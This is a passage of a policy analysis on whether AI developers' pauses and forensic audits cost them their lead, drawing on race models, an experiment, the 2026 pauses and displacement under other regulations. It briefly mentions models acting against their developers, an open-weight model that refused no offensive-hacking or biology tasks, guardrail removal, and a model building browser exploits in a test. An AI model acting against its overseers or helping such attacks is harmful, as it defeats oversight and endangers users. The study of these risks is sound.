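The same equation shows how much of the lead a shorter stop uses up. After t months, the follower has closed a share

(1 + 1/u) × (1 − e^(−dt))

of the gap. In the example, d is about 0.13 per month. A full stop of 11 days closes about 6 per cent of the gap and leaves a lead of about 5.6 months. A full stop of three months closes about 41 per cent and leaves about 3.5 months. OpenAI's September pause also lasted 11 days, but it covered only the company's most capable models, so 6 per cent is probably too high for it.

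Diffusion hardly helps the leader during short stops. An eleven-day stop lasts only 6 per cent as long as a six-month lead, so the lead shrinks almost day for day. Diffusion helps more during longer stops. A follower that did all its own research at a constant speed would close half of a six-month gap in three months, compared with 41 per cent here.

Diffusion also helps the leader pull away again after it restarts, if it returns to its old speed. The follower is now closer, so it has less to learn from the leader and moves more slowly than before. Gan shows that the gap moves towards a resting level of (v − a)/d, where v is the leader's speed. At the old speed, that level is the original gap. In the six-month example, the leader regains half the lost ground in a little over five months.

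If the leader keeps stopping and restarting, the lead settles into a cycle. Calculated from Gan's equations, its lowest point comes at the end of each stop:

| Schedule of full stops | Lead at the end of each stop |
|---|---|
| 11 days in every three months | 4.9 months |
| Three months in every year | 2.9 months |
| Three months in every six | 1.5 months |

This follower does not overtake the leader even under the last schedule, in which the leader is paused half the time. The follower's own research speed is only a fifth of the leader's full speed, which is still well below the leader's average speed.

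A follower that can move at the leader's full speed without any help is much more dangerous, because the leader never regains the time it loses. A six-month lead then disappears during the seventeenth 11-day stop, or at the end of the second three-month stop. The concern that small audits will add up is therefore strongest when the rival learns little from the company being audited.

### Gan's scenario with growing computing capacity

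These examples assume constant speeds. In the full model from *Agreements Have a Clock*, both countries' computing capacity grows and better AI speeds up research. The follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader. In this model, the leader can pause for at most 12.0 months without being overtaken.

That figure does not confirm the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year, because Gan chose the diffusion rate and the follower's research speed to reproduce it. Nobody has measured the 81 per cent. If catching up takes twelve months in the constant-speed version, the follower gets 94 per cent of its progress from the leader when the lead is four months, and 58 per cent when it is eight. The model is more useful for showing what would lengthen or shorten the catch-up time than for estimating it.

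Halving the diffusion rate extends the longest pause from 12.0 to 15.2 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to only 13.5 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly the aim of chip export controls, extends it to only 13.4. A leader that uses a pause to stop others from copying its work can therefore recover some of the time it loses. The AI Futures Project argues that American security is currently so weak that China might obtain superhuman AI right after American companies built it. Slowing down while security improves could even give the United States a larger lead at that level. OpenAI and Anthropic both spent part of their 2026 stops on security, though securing a model's parameters doesn't prevent customers from distilling the model using outputs they buy.

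A leader that slows down can keep its lead for much longer than one that halts. In Gan's scenario, at equal capability, the follower's own research would run at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed. If research speed rises with the square root of computing capacity, the leader can match that speed by devoting 0.86 per cent of its capacity to capability research, instead of its usual 50 per cent. Above that share, the follower never overtakes. At 0.5 per cent, the follower passes the leader after about 20 months. Just above the 0.86 per cent limit, however, the lead shrinks almost to nothing, and the leader has no time to react to a surprise.

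The results are much less favourable when the rivals are alike. If the follower has as much computing capacity as the leader and learns nothing from it, a six-month gap takes only 4.4 months to close, because the follower repeats the leader's progress with more chips than the leader had at the time. This case is probably a better model of the competition between Anthropic and Google than the case of America and China is. By Gan's formula, an equally equipped rival 52 days behind would need about 47 days to catch up with a company that stopped completely. Anthropic's postponement of at least 42 days would have been uncomfortably close to that if it had covered all the company's research.

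Growing computing capacity also makes a pause harder to sustain, even when both countries observe it. The capability gap stays the same, but a country that breaks the agreement later has more chips to use. In Gan's scenario, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it waited a year, and 5.7 months if it waited two. Monitoring has to become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks, and eventually it costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

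The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose illustrative values for the cost of monitoring and for how much governments value survival and control. Gan also assumes that capacity doubles every six months, but growth may be slower. Bogaart and colleagues report that worldwide additions to AI computing capacity double every nine months. Slower growth would give an agreement more time.

One result supports the critics of audits. Gan compares several rules that bind the leader while the follower keeps racing. If the leader runs at full speed, the scenario has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule that makes researchers use older models, which resembles a waiting period, lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the total risk to 87 per cent. A monthly limit on risk raises it to 97 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end, so the follower narrows the gap when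 AI is most dangerous. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with the spare computing capacity going to safety research, lowers the total risk to 29 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on two assumptions. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Gan also assumes that whoever first reaches top-expert-dominating AI ends the danger from the other side, for example by intervening to stop it. If the follower's development continues anyway, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 per cent.

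### Is the rival less careful?

When an American AI company pauses, the American rival that gains is often one that also pauses at times, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. Either company would need some evidence that the other is much less careful to justify skipping an audit to stay ahead of it.

Incident records alone cannot show which companies are more careful. OpenAI disclosed serious failures, but a company that monitored its models less would have found and reported fewer. The AI Futures Project wants companies to share details of incidents, but doubts that many will do so alone because it is not in their competitive interest. Many companies have begun giving such information to METR for its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report gives no numerical estimates of risk, so it does not provide a simple ranking of how careful companies are.

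At least one Chinese developer's model has been tested directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, although it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in those fields. This is good evidence that its developer, Z.ai, put little effort into preventing misuse, or at least little effective effort.

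The comparison is weaker evidence about audits, because refusals protect against malicious users, while a forensic pause mainly deals with a model that acts against its own developer's wishes. A developer could train a model to refuse every dangerous request and still never examine what its agents did during training. A fairer comparison would also use models of equal capability, such as the older Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which AISI rated level with GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. And one model from one company is little evidence about the rest of China's developers.

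Users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. This is a problem regardless of the developer's nationality or good intentions. Amazon's Ergo is also open-weight, so even if Amazon carefully trained it to refuse harmful requests, users could remove those refusals.

An open-weight model can do damage without being in the lead. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. A pause by the leading companies would not take that ability away, but it might delay the next one by giving open-weight developers less to distil.

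The risk in Gan's scenario depends heavily on how careful the follower is. Suppose again that the follower goes on to develop top-expert-dominating AI even if the leader gets there first. If the follower builds up safety knowledge as fast as the leader at full speed, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 94 to 62 per cent, instead of from 99 to 94. If the follower learns at only half that rate but adopts half of the leader's safety advances, the pause lowers the chance from 94 to 47 per cent. A leader that publishes what it learns during an audit could therefore reduce the danger from a less careful rival, even one that later overtakes it.

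## Predicting what rivals do when one developer stops

Estimates of catch-up time usually assume that rivals carry on as before when the leader stops. Researchers who have modelled the rivals' choice disagree about whether rivals would speed up or slow down, mainly because their models differ in what a developer gains by winning and how much it can see of its competitors' work.

### Safety as a handicap

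*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work builds on, in which taking care slows a team down. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

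A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because safety can change a score by at most one point.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. Both start at the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. A team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever s is above one half. Both teams cut safety until s is 0.5, and the chance of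 disaster is 50 per cent.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent. A weak team knows it will rarely win, so it loses little by taking risks, and a strong team has to take more risk to stay ahead of it. Each team sets its safety level at half its capability. The more capable of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety level is 1/3.

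If both capabilities are public, the leader can work out how safe it can be and still win. Call its safety level s and its lead in capability Δ. To win, the follower would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the follower (1 − e)s, so it has no reason to cut its safety to win as long as s is no more than Δ/e. When e is 1, the leader's safety level can be as high as its lead. The average lead between two random teams is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again 67 per cent.

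The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but skill matters twice as much (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same as the first row, but half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same as the first row, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

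More teams usually mean more risk, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the danger it creates by cutting corners. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ at 10 and e at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent.

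Leading AI companies publish test scores, so their position is closest to the model's case in which every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In that case, a leader whose safety level rises after an audit stays in first place as long as the level is below Δ/e, where Δ is its capability lead and e is the enmity between teams. Halving the enmity raises this limit as much as doubling the lead. But teams in the model choose their safety level only once, so it doesn't cover a company that stops, watches its rivals and starts again.

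### Gan's hurdle for one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan assumes that if one company loses control of its AI, the catastrophe costs every company its business. Gan adds up the monthly risk of catastrophe over the whole takeoff, and uses "hurdle" to mean how much a month's delay must lower this total before a company accepts the delay. A hurdle of 1 per cent a month means that a month's delay must lower the total by 0.01.

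In the baseline, three equal companies race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A company that delays by a month loses 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff: 0.25 per cent because its profits come later, and 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win the commercial prize, which Gan sets at half of the industry's value. A company that delays alone reduces only its own third of the danger, so a month that would lower the total by 8.3 per cent if all three delayed lowers it by only about 2.75 per cent. Delaying alone is therefore worthwhile for a company only if the same delay by all three would lower the total danger by at least 8.3 per cent.

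As a formula, the hurdle is

r + (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early. Discounting contributes r, or 0.25 per cent. Each company ignores the danger it imposes on the other two, which contributes (N − 1)r, or 0.50 per cent. The contest for the prize contributes κ(N − 1)π = 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent.

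If a common rule makes all three companies delay together, nobody's chance of winning changes and the group benefits from the whole reduction in danger, so only the 0.25 per cent for discounting remains to be offset. A delay that lowered the total danger by 5 per cent a month would therefore benefit the three companies as a group, though each would refuse to delay alone.

Gan chose κ so that the racing companies would put half of their computing power into capability research. The 7.5 per cent follows from that assumed speed, which nobody has measured. If racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the hurdle would be 1.7 per cent, about seven times the common rule's. The contest's share of the extra risk that racing causes would also fall from 65 per cent to 44, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes.

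### What a delay does to the chance of winning

Gan calculates each company's chance of the prize from the dates at which the companies arrive. With three companies arriving at T₁, T₂ and T₃, the first one's chance is

e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

The chances depend only on the differences between the companies' dates. Three companies with the same date each have a chance of one third. If one falls three months behind, κ times its delay is 0.225, and e^(−0.225) is about 0.799. Its chance is then 0.799/(1 + 1 + 0.799), or about 28.5 per cent.

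An 11-day delay, the length of OpenAI's September pause, would lower the chance from 33.3 to about 32.7 per cent. A six-week delay, the minimum length of Anthropic's postponement, would lower it to 31.1 per cent if Anthropic made up none of the lost time. These figures depend on κ, which would be much higher if the first company to arrive took nearly everything. In that case, even a short delay would lower the chance substantially.

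A pause that makes AI safer can be worth these losses even to a selfish company. In the baseline, falling three months behind reduces a company's expected payoff, including both the prize and later profits, by about 8 per cent. The chance that everyone avoids catastrophe would have to rise from 25 to about 27 per cent to make up for that. For an 11-day delay, it would have to rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. An audit might well achieve that if it found and fixed a serious fault, but if it found nothing, the company would lose some of its expected payoff for little benefit.

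### How rivals respond in Gan's model

When one company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win the prize. This can encourage them to speed up, because a company with a good chance of winning gains more from a head start than one with little chance. But their better odds also make their businesses worth more, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe.

Which effect is stronger depends on the ratio of the prize to the value each company has whether or not it wins. Gan shows that when one company slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if this ratio is above N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies, and speed up if it is below. This threshold is 0 for two companies, so a single rival always slows down. It is 3 for three companies and 8 for four. The baseline has three companies and a ratio of exactly 3, so the rivals don't respond to a small slowdown. With a fourth company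 and the same ratio, they would speed up.

Large slowdowns do affect the baseline rivals. All three companies start with 50 per cent of their computing power in capability research:

| One company cuts its research share to | Each rival's research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if a common rule imposed the same cut on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
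| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A cut by one company reduces the chance of catastrophe by only 27 to 30 per cent as much as the same cut applied to every company. This is mainly because the other companies account for two thirds of the danger. If one company made the cut to 0.06 per cent and its rivals ignored it, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 61 per cent. Because the rivals also slow down, it falls to 57 per cent. The company that makes the cut would arrive about four years after its rivals and have roughly a 1 per cent chance of the prize.

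Gan's results support the critics' view that a company acting alone loses a lot and achieves much less than a common rule would. They don't support the view that acting alone makes matters worse, because the chance of catastrophe falls in every row. But Gan gives every company the same share of computing power for safety research, so the model leaves out the less careful developer that critics worry about most.

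In Gan's model, companies also offset part of any safety improvement by racing faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at the old speed. But the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, which would bring the chance of catastrophe back up to 66 per cent. The race also speeds up with more competitors. The hurdle is 5.0 per cent with two companies, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four.

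### Letting the follower catch up

In Gan's model, companies choose one research share and keep it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm that is racing. Danger begins only when the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research can handle. A disaster can then end both firms' profits, and a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety research has caught up.

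Suppose that racing ahead of safety research, instead of keeping pace with it, adds 4 percentage points a month to a firm's profit growth, and that a rival doing the same takes 2 points away. Suppose also that the risk is the same in every month that capability is ahead of safety. If that risk is below 2 per cent a month, the firms race, because each does better when both race than when both hold back. If it is above 4 per cent, perpetual racing cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 2 and 4 per cent, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

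In the cooperative outcome, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research slows down or stops while the follower races. Once the follower draws level, both firms keep pace with safety research, so the leader loses its lead but is not overtaken. This works only if the leader expects the follower to slow down after drawing level. In one of the paper's examples, the rival will race whatever happens. Slowing down until the rival draws level and then racing is worth 0.3396 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth 0.3448. The leader therefore races, although the difference is only 1.5 per cent. At the same level of risk, it would slow down if it trusted the rival to do the same after drawing level.

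Cooperation is also harder to start late. If capability is already far beyond what safety research can handle, safety would take so long to catch up that the firms prefer to keep racing despite the danger. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research progresses faster, the risk is higher, or the firms are more patient.

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a firm can break an agreement for some time before its rival notices. If safety research advances at half the speed of racing, a firm that races unseen for three months gains a month and a half of full-speed progress on its rival. In the middle range of risk, cooperation therefore lasts only if the firms learn of each other's progress quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. Even full openness would not make restraint worthwhile when the risk is low, but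 restraint can last despite any delay when the risk is high enough.

### Stops that rivals cannot see

A company that stops may also have trouble convincing its rivals that it has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop for good. In their model, only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep profiting from their existing technology.

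If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop by the point where the danger of going further exceeds the profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival keeps racing, and the danger continues. When the news is slow enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by stopping alone, and in that equilibrium disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, however, this requires news to take on average more than 15 times as long to arrive as the expected time until disaster, because the example makes racing very dangerous and a safe future very valuable. The economists also find that the firms might still coordinate on stopping even when news is slow, so disaster is not inevitable.

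When firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped, they race less far past the point where both should have stopped, but each would still rather stop second. This preference becomes a problem when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. Both firms race until disaster if trust is very low, and nearly always stop if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm, because a firm may prefer to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped.

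In the same example, suppose a firm thinks there is only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 times the expected time until disaster, the two can still stop at an agreed moment, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If news takes less than about 0.56 times the expected time until disaster, a firm can risk stopping first and hope the other follows. Between these limits, both firms keep racing until disaster in every equilibrium.

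### Why the models disagree

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous. Teams learn how capable everyone is and then make a single choice about safety, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast news usually makes the race safer, because firms learn what a rival has just done and can reward restraint or respond to a speedup by speeding up themselves. Leading AI companies can learn both kinds of information about their rivals. Publishing test scores alone may therefore intensify a race, while evidence that a company has stopped may calm it.

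If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow down as much as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

Researchers also disagree about whether losing the race can be worse than a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a rival's success is at most as bad as a disaster, and that a hated rival's success is exactly as bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let a catastrophe be much worse than losing. They model two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of experts.

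If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. If it would be mild compared with the advantage of winning, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the countries may need to trust each other before they pause, or the leader may pause while the follower races. Roussel and colleagues call this last case subversion, and it is very close to what critics of unilateral pauses fear. The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, while the follower's best chance is to cut corners. The follower is less careful because it is behind, even though both countries in the model have the same choices and the same fear of catastrophe.

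The models also differ in what a pause achieves. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping ends the danger, so a leader is safe as soon as it and its rival have both stopped. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a system that is already too capable stays dangerous until safety research catches up. Under that assumption, a pause that doesn't speed up safety research is less attractive, while a forensic pause that repairs a fault is more attractive.

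### An experiment on falling behind

If followers take more risks because they are behind, this might show in how people play a simple racing game. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

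Choosing Unsafe exposed the winner to a possible setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the game. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a setback, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and the 90 per cent groups, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups.

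The clearest of the other patterns was that players copied each other. After an opponent's Unsafe choice, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high as after a Safe one, enough to raise a 45 per cent chance to 66 per cent. But in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs, the ratio was about 1.3 for players who had themselves just chosen Safe, narrowly short of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may come from pairs that settled into risky habits early in the game.

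The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048), but this result was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

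The game also differs from an AI race in ways that matter for pauses. Players could not stop, and a setback hurt only the winner, so there was no risk of a shared catastrophe. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the patterns don't prove that choices in one round caused those in the next. The experiment provides some evidence that rivals respond to caution by being more careful themselves, but little that being behind makes people reckless.

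### What rivals did after the 2026 pauses

Some company leaders had said before the pauses that they would stop if everyone did. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were sure to join. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but warned that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

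No leading rival is known to have matched OpenAI's first pause. In mid-August, Anthropic still said it didn't need to pause, and on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, it released Claude Fable 5.1. Public statements became more cooperative in September. Fudenberg and Koh note that after Amodei called for pacing frontier development, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon expressed support. On 29 September, during OpenAI's second pause, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed a White House accord on safety audits, though Gan notes that the accord doesn't limit the speed of development. Anthropic didn't postpone a training run of its own until November.

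OpenAI still shared first place with Anthropic on Epoch AI's index in late October, about four weeks after it resumed frontier training, although Google had drawn closer to both. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had put Anthropic ahead.

OpenAI's pauses are a poor explanation for these gains. Frontier models take months to develop, so Anthropic must have begun work on Fable 5.1 well before it could have known about the first pause. OpenAI announced that two-week pause only after it had ended, so rivals had little chance to exploit it while it lasted. Google's progress in October brought it closer to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic had not yet postponed anything.

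OpenAI might have had a stronger model ready by November if it had never stopped. Even then, the two short pauses might not be the reason, because its largest training run stayed on hold for longer and stricter security slowed other work. Nobody outside the company can separate these effects by looking at release dates.

The effect on OpenAI's commercial position is even harder to find. A company's sales depend on its prices, products and computing capacity as well as its place in a ranking, and OpenAI kept working on its products during the first pause. By Gan's formula, an 11-day delay lowers a company's chance of the prize by about 0.6 percentage points, which would be too small to detect among normal changes in sales or share prices. The fall in AI shares after the leaders' call for restraint is little evidence of which company gained on another, because it affected the industry broadly.

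Rivals may also have changed what they said for other reasons. By September, they had seen the attack on Hugging Face, a petition from their own employees and growing political interest in regulation. Some may have wanted to influence rules they expected anyway.

Anthropic's postponement should be a better test of how rivals respond. The company announced it with most of the delay still to come, and it will last at least six weeks, so competitors have time to change their plans. Signs that they were taking advantage of the delay would include starting a training run earlier than planned, or suddenly moving staff and computing power into capability research.

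## Checking whether regulated work moved elsewhere

The 2026 pauses are too recent to show whether work moves to developers who don't pause, but other industries have decades of records. In five fields, people have tried to measure how much work moved elsewhere after a rule restricted some organisations. Hardly any moved in some cases, but a large part of a national market moved in others.

### Factories and clean-air rules

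The US Clean Air Act created something close to an experiment. From the early 1970s, the federal government labelled counties by whether their air met its limits for carbon monoxide, ozone, sulphur dioxide and airborne particles. In a county that failed the limit for a pollutant, factories emitting it had to install the cleanest available equipment whenever they invested heavily, and states set emission limits for existing plants. From 1977, anyone who added a new source of pollution there also had to arrange a larger cut in emissions elsewhere in the county. Factories in counties that met the limits faced much lighter rules.

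Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, used 1.75 million plant records from 1967 to 1987 to compare the growth of polluting factories in failing and passing counties. Clean factories served as a check. A local recession would hurt clean and polluting plants alike, so any extra loss among the polluting ones probably came from the rules. Over 15 years, polluting industries in the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those in the passing counties, or 3.4 per cent of American manufacturing employment. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 118,000 to 1.07 million jobs. Investment and output seem to have fallen too, but the confidence intervals for those estimates include zero.

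This comparison's main weakness is that it counts some jobs twice. If a plant with 100 jobs moves from a failing county to a passing one, the first county loses 100 jobs and the second gains 100, so the difference between them grows by 200. If all the work had moved this way, the failing counties would actually have lost about 295,000 jobs, and the country would have lost none. Greenstone doubts that all of it moved, because counties often switched between passing and failing, and steelworks and paper mills are expensive to move. He can't tell from his data how much work went abroad.

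Greenstone used readings from pollution monitors to work out which counties had failed pollution limits before 1978. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, checked the official labels and found that the government had at first judged neighbouring counties as a group. One dirty county was enough to fail the whole group, so in 1972 two thirds of all counties failed the limit for particles. Using these labels, they found no significant effect on jobs between 1969 and 1976. In 1978 the government began to judge each county separately, and the number failing for particles dropped from 2,069 to 433. The failing counties then lost about 500,000 jobs by 1988 compared with the others.

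Congress had also made the rules stricter in 1977, and Cropper and colleagues can't fully separate the two changes. But the timing fits the idea that displacement depends on having a less regulated place nearby. When most of the country had the same label, a factory owner gained little by moving to the next county.

Longer moves were rarer. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, describes a study of New York State in which failing counties attracted 63 per cent fewer relocating plants than passing ones. An older study of how companies chose between states found no systematic effect of regulation. Between countries, a 10 per cent wider gap in energy prices raised imports by only 0.2 per cent on average. Neighbouring counties have similar wages, customers and transport, so a difference in regulation can decide where a plant goes.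 Between countries, those other factors differ too, and they usually matter more than the cost of compliance. In 2005 that cost was about 0.4 per cent of turnover for the average American factory and 1 per cent in steel, paper and oil refining.

Some industries lose much more than the average. When British Columbia introduced a carbon tax, total employment rose by about 2 per cent, but a tax of 10 Canadian dollars a tonne cut jobs in basic chemicals by an estimated 30 per cent. American multinationals with plants in counties that failed the clean-air limits increased their foreign output by 9 per cent. The international studies probably understate the displacement that would occur without exemptions, since governments may exempt the exporters most likely to leave.

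Carbon dioxide is the closest environmental parallel to AI because it does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and a dangerous AI system is about equally dangerous in any country. Factory smoke may do less damage if it moves to a county with clean air, so displacement cancels more of the benefit of a rule on carbon or AI than of a rule on smoke. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* found that Europe's carbon market reduced emissions by 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, and that its effects on companies' economic results were either insignificant or positive. This is encouraging, although European governments gave away most of the permits in those years, which protected companies from much of the cost.

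### Mortgages and lenders outside the banking rules

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American regulators made banks hold more capital against their loans and supervised them more closely. Non-bank mortgage companies, which lend without taking deposits, escaped most of these rules. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018), Greg Buchak and three co-authors found that non-banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

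They compared local markets where pressure on banks rose more with markets where it rose less. Banks cut their lending most where the pressure rose most, and non-banks replaced part of the lost lending. The economists also built a model of the market, in which regulation accounts for about 60 per cent of the non-banks' growth and better technology for about 30 per cent. The local comparisons are the stronger evidence, because the 60 per cent depends on the model's assumptions about borrowers and lenders. Some of the pressure came from lawsuits over old mortgages, and a new rule would not necessarily bring similar lawsuits.

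The work did not return to the banks. GAO's *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that non-banks serviced 27 per cent of the mortgages in federally backed securities in 2014 and 66 per cent in 2024. Servicing means collecting payments and passing them on to investors. American Banker's *Largest lenders generate 20% of total mortgage volume* puts independent mortgage banks' share of new lending in 2025 at 57.8 per cent. These later figures have no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the continued growth the banking rules caused.

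Of the five fields, mortgages come closest to what critics of AI audits fear, because the work moved to non-banks, which have less oversight. No federal regulator comprehensively supervises their financial safety. GAO warns that they have less money to fall back on than banks and depend on short-term credit that may disappear in a downturn. The failure of a large non-bank could disrupt the mortgage market and cost the government money.

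Non-banks could grow so much because they sold their loans into the same federally backed securities as banks did. In a later paper, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found that disruptions in the market where lenders sell their loans affect lending much more than changes in capital requirements do. Access to that market also gave the government a way to extend its rules to non-banks, though regulators took more than a decade after the crisis to do so. Ginnie Mae, a government corporation that guarantees some of the securities, announced a capital requirement for non-banks in 2022. By October 2025, 15 states had adopted all or part of a set of model standards, or similar ones.

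### Stem cells and federal money

In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that built on the field's early discoveries. They compared American with foreign output before and after the announcement, and used other areas of biology to estimate what would have happened without the policy.

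American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the United States then made up much of it. Researchers at elite universities and Americans with foreign partners led the recovery. Scientists with good connections and other sources of money could get around the limits, while others had fewer options.

The estimate depends on whether stem-cell research would otherwise have grown like the fields used for comparison. Paper counts are also a poor measure of who made the most important discoveries. The recovery doesn't show that funding limits stop mattering after two years, since other funders stepped in. California's voters, for example, approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004.

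### Satellites without American parts

In 1999, after American companies had given improper help to Chinese rocket makers, the United States began to regulate exports of commercial satellites and their parts as weapons. Foreign buyers now needed the State Department's permission, which could be slow and uncertain, and it became almost impossible to launch satellites with American components on Chinese rockets. The European manufacturer now known as Thales Alenia Space responded by designing satellites that it advertised as free of restricted American parts, and China launched several of them.

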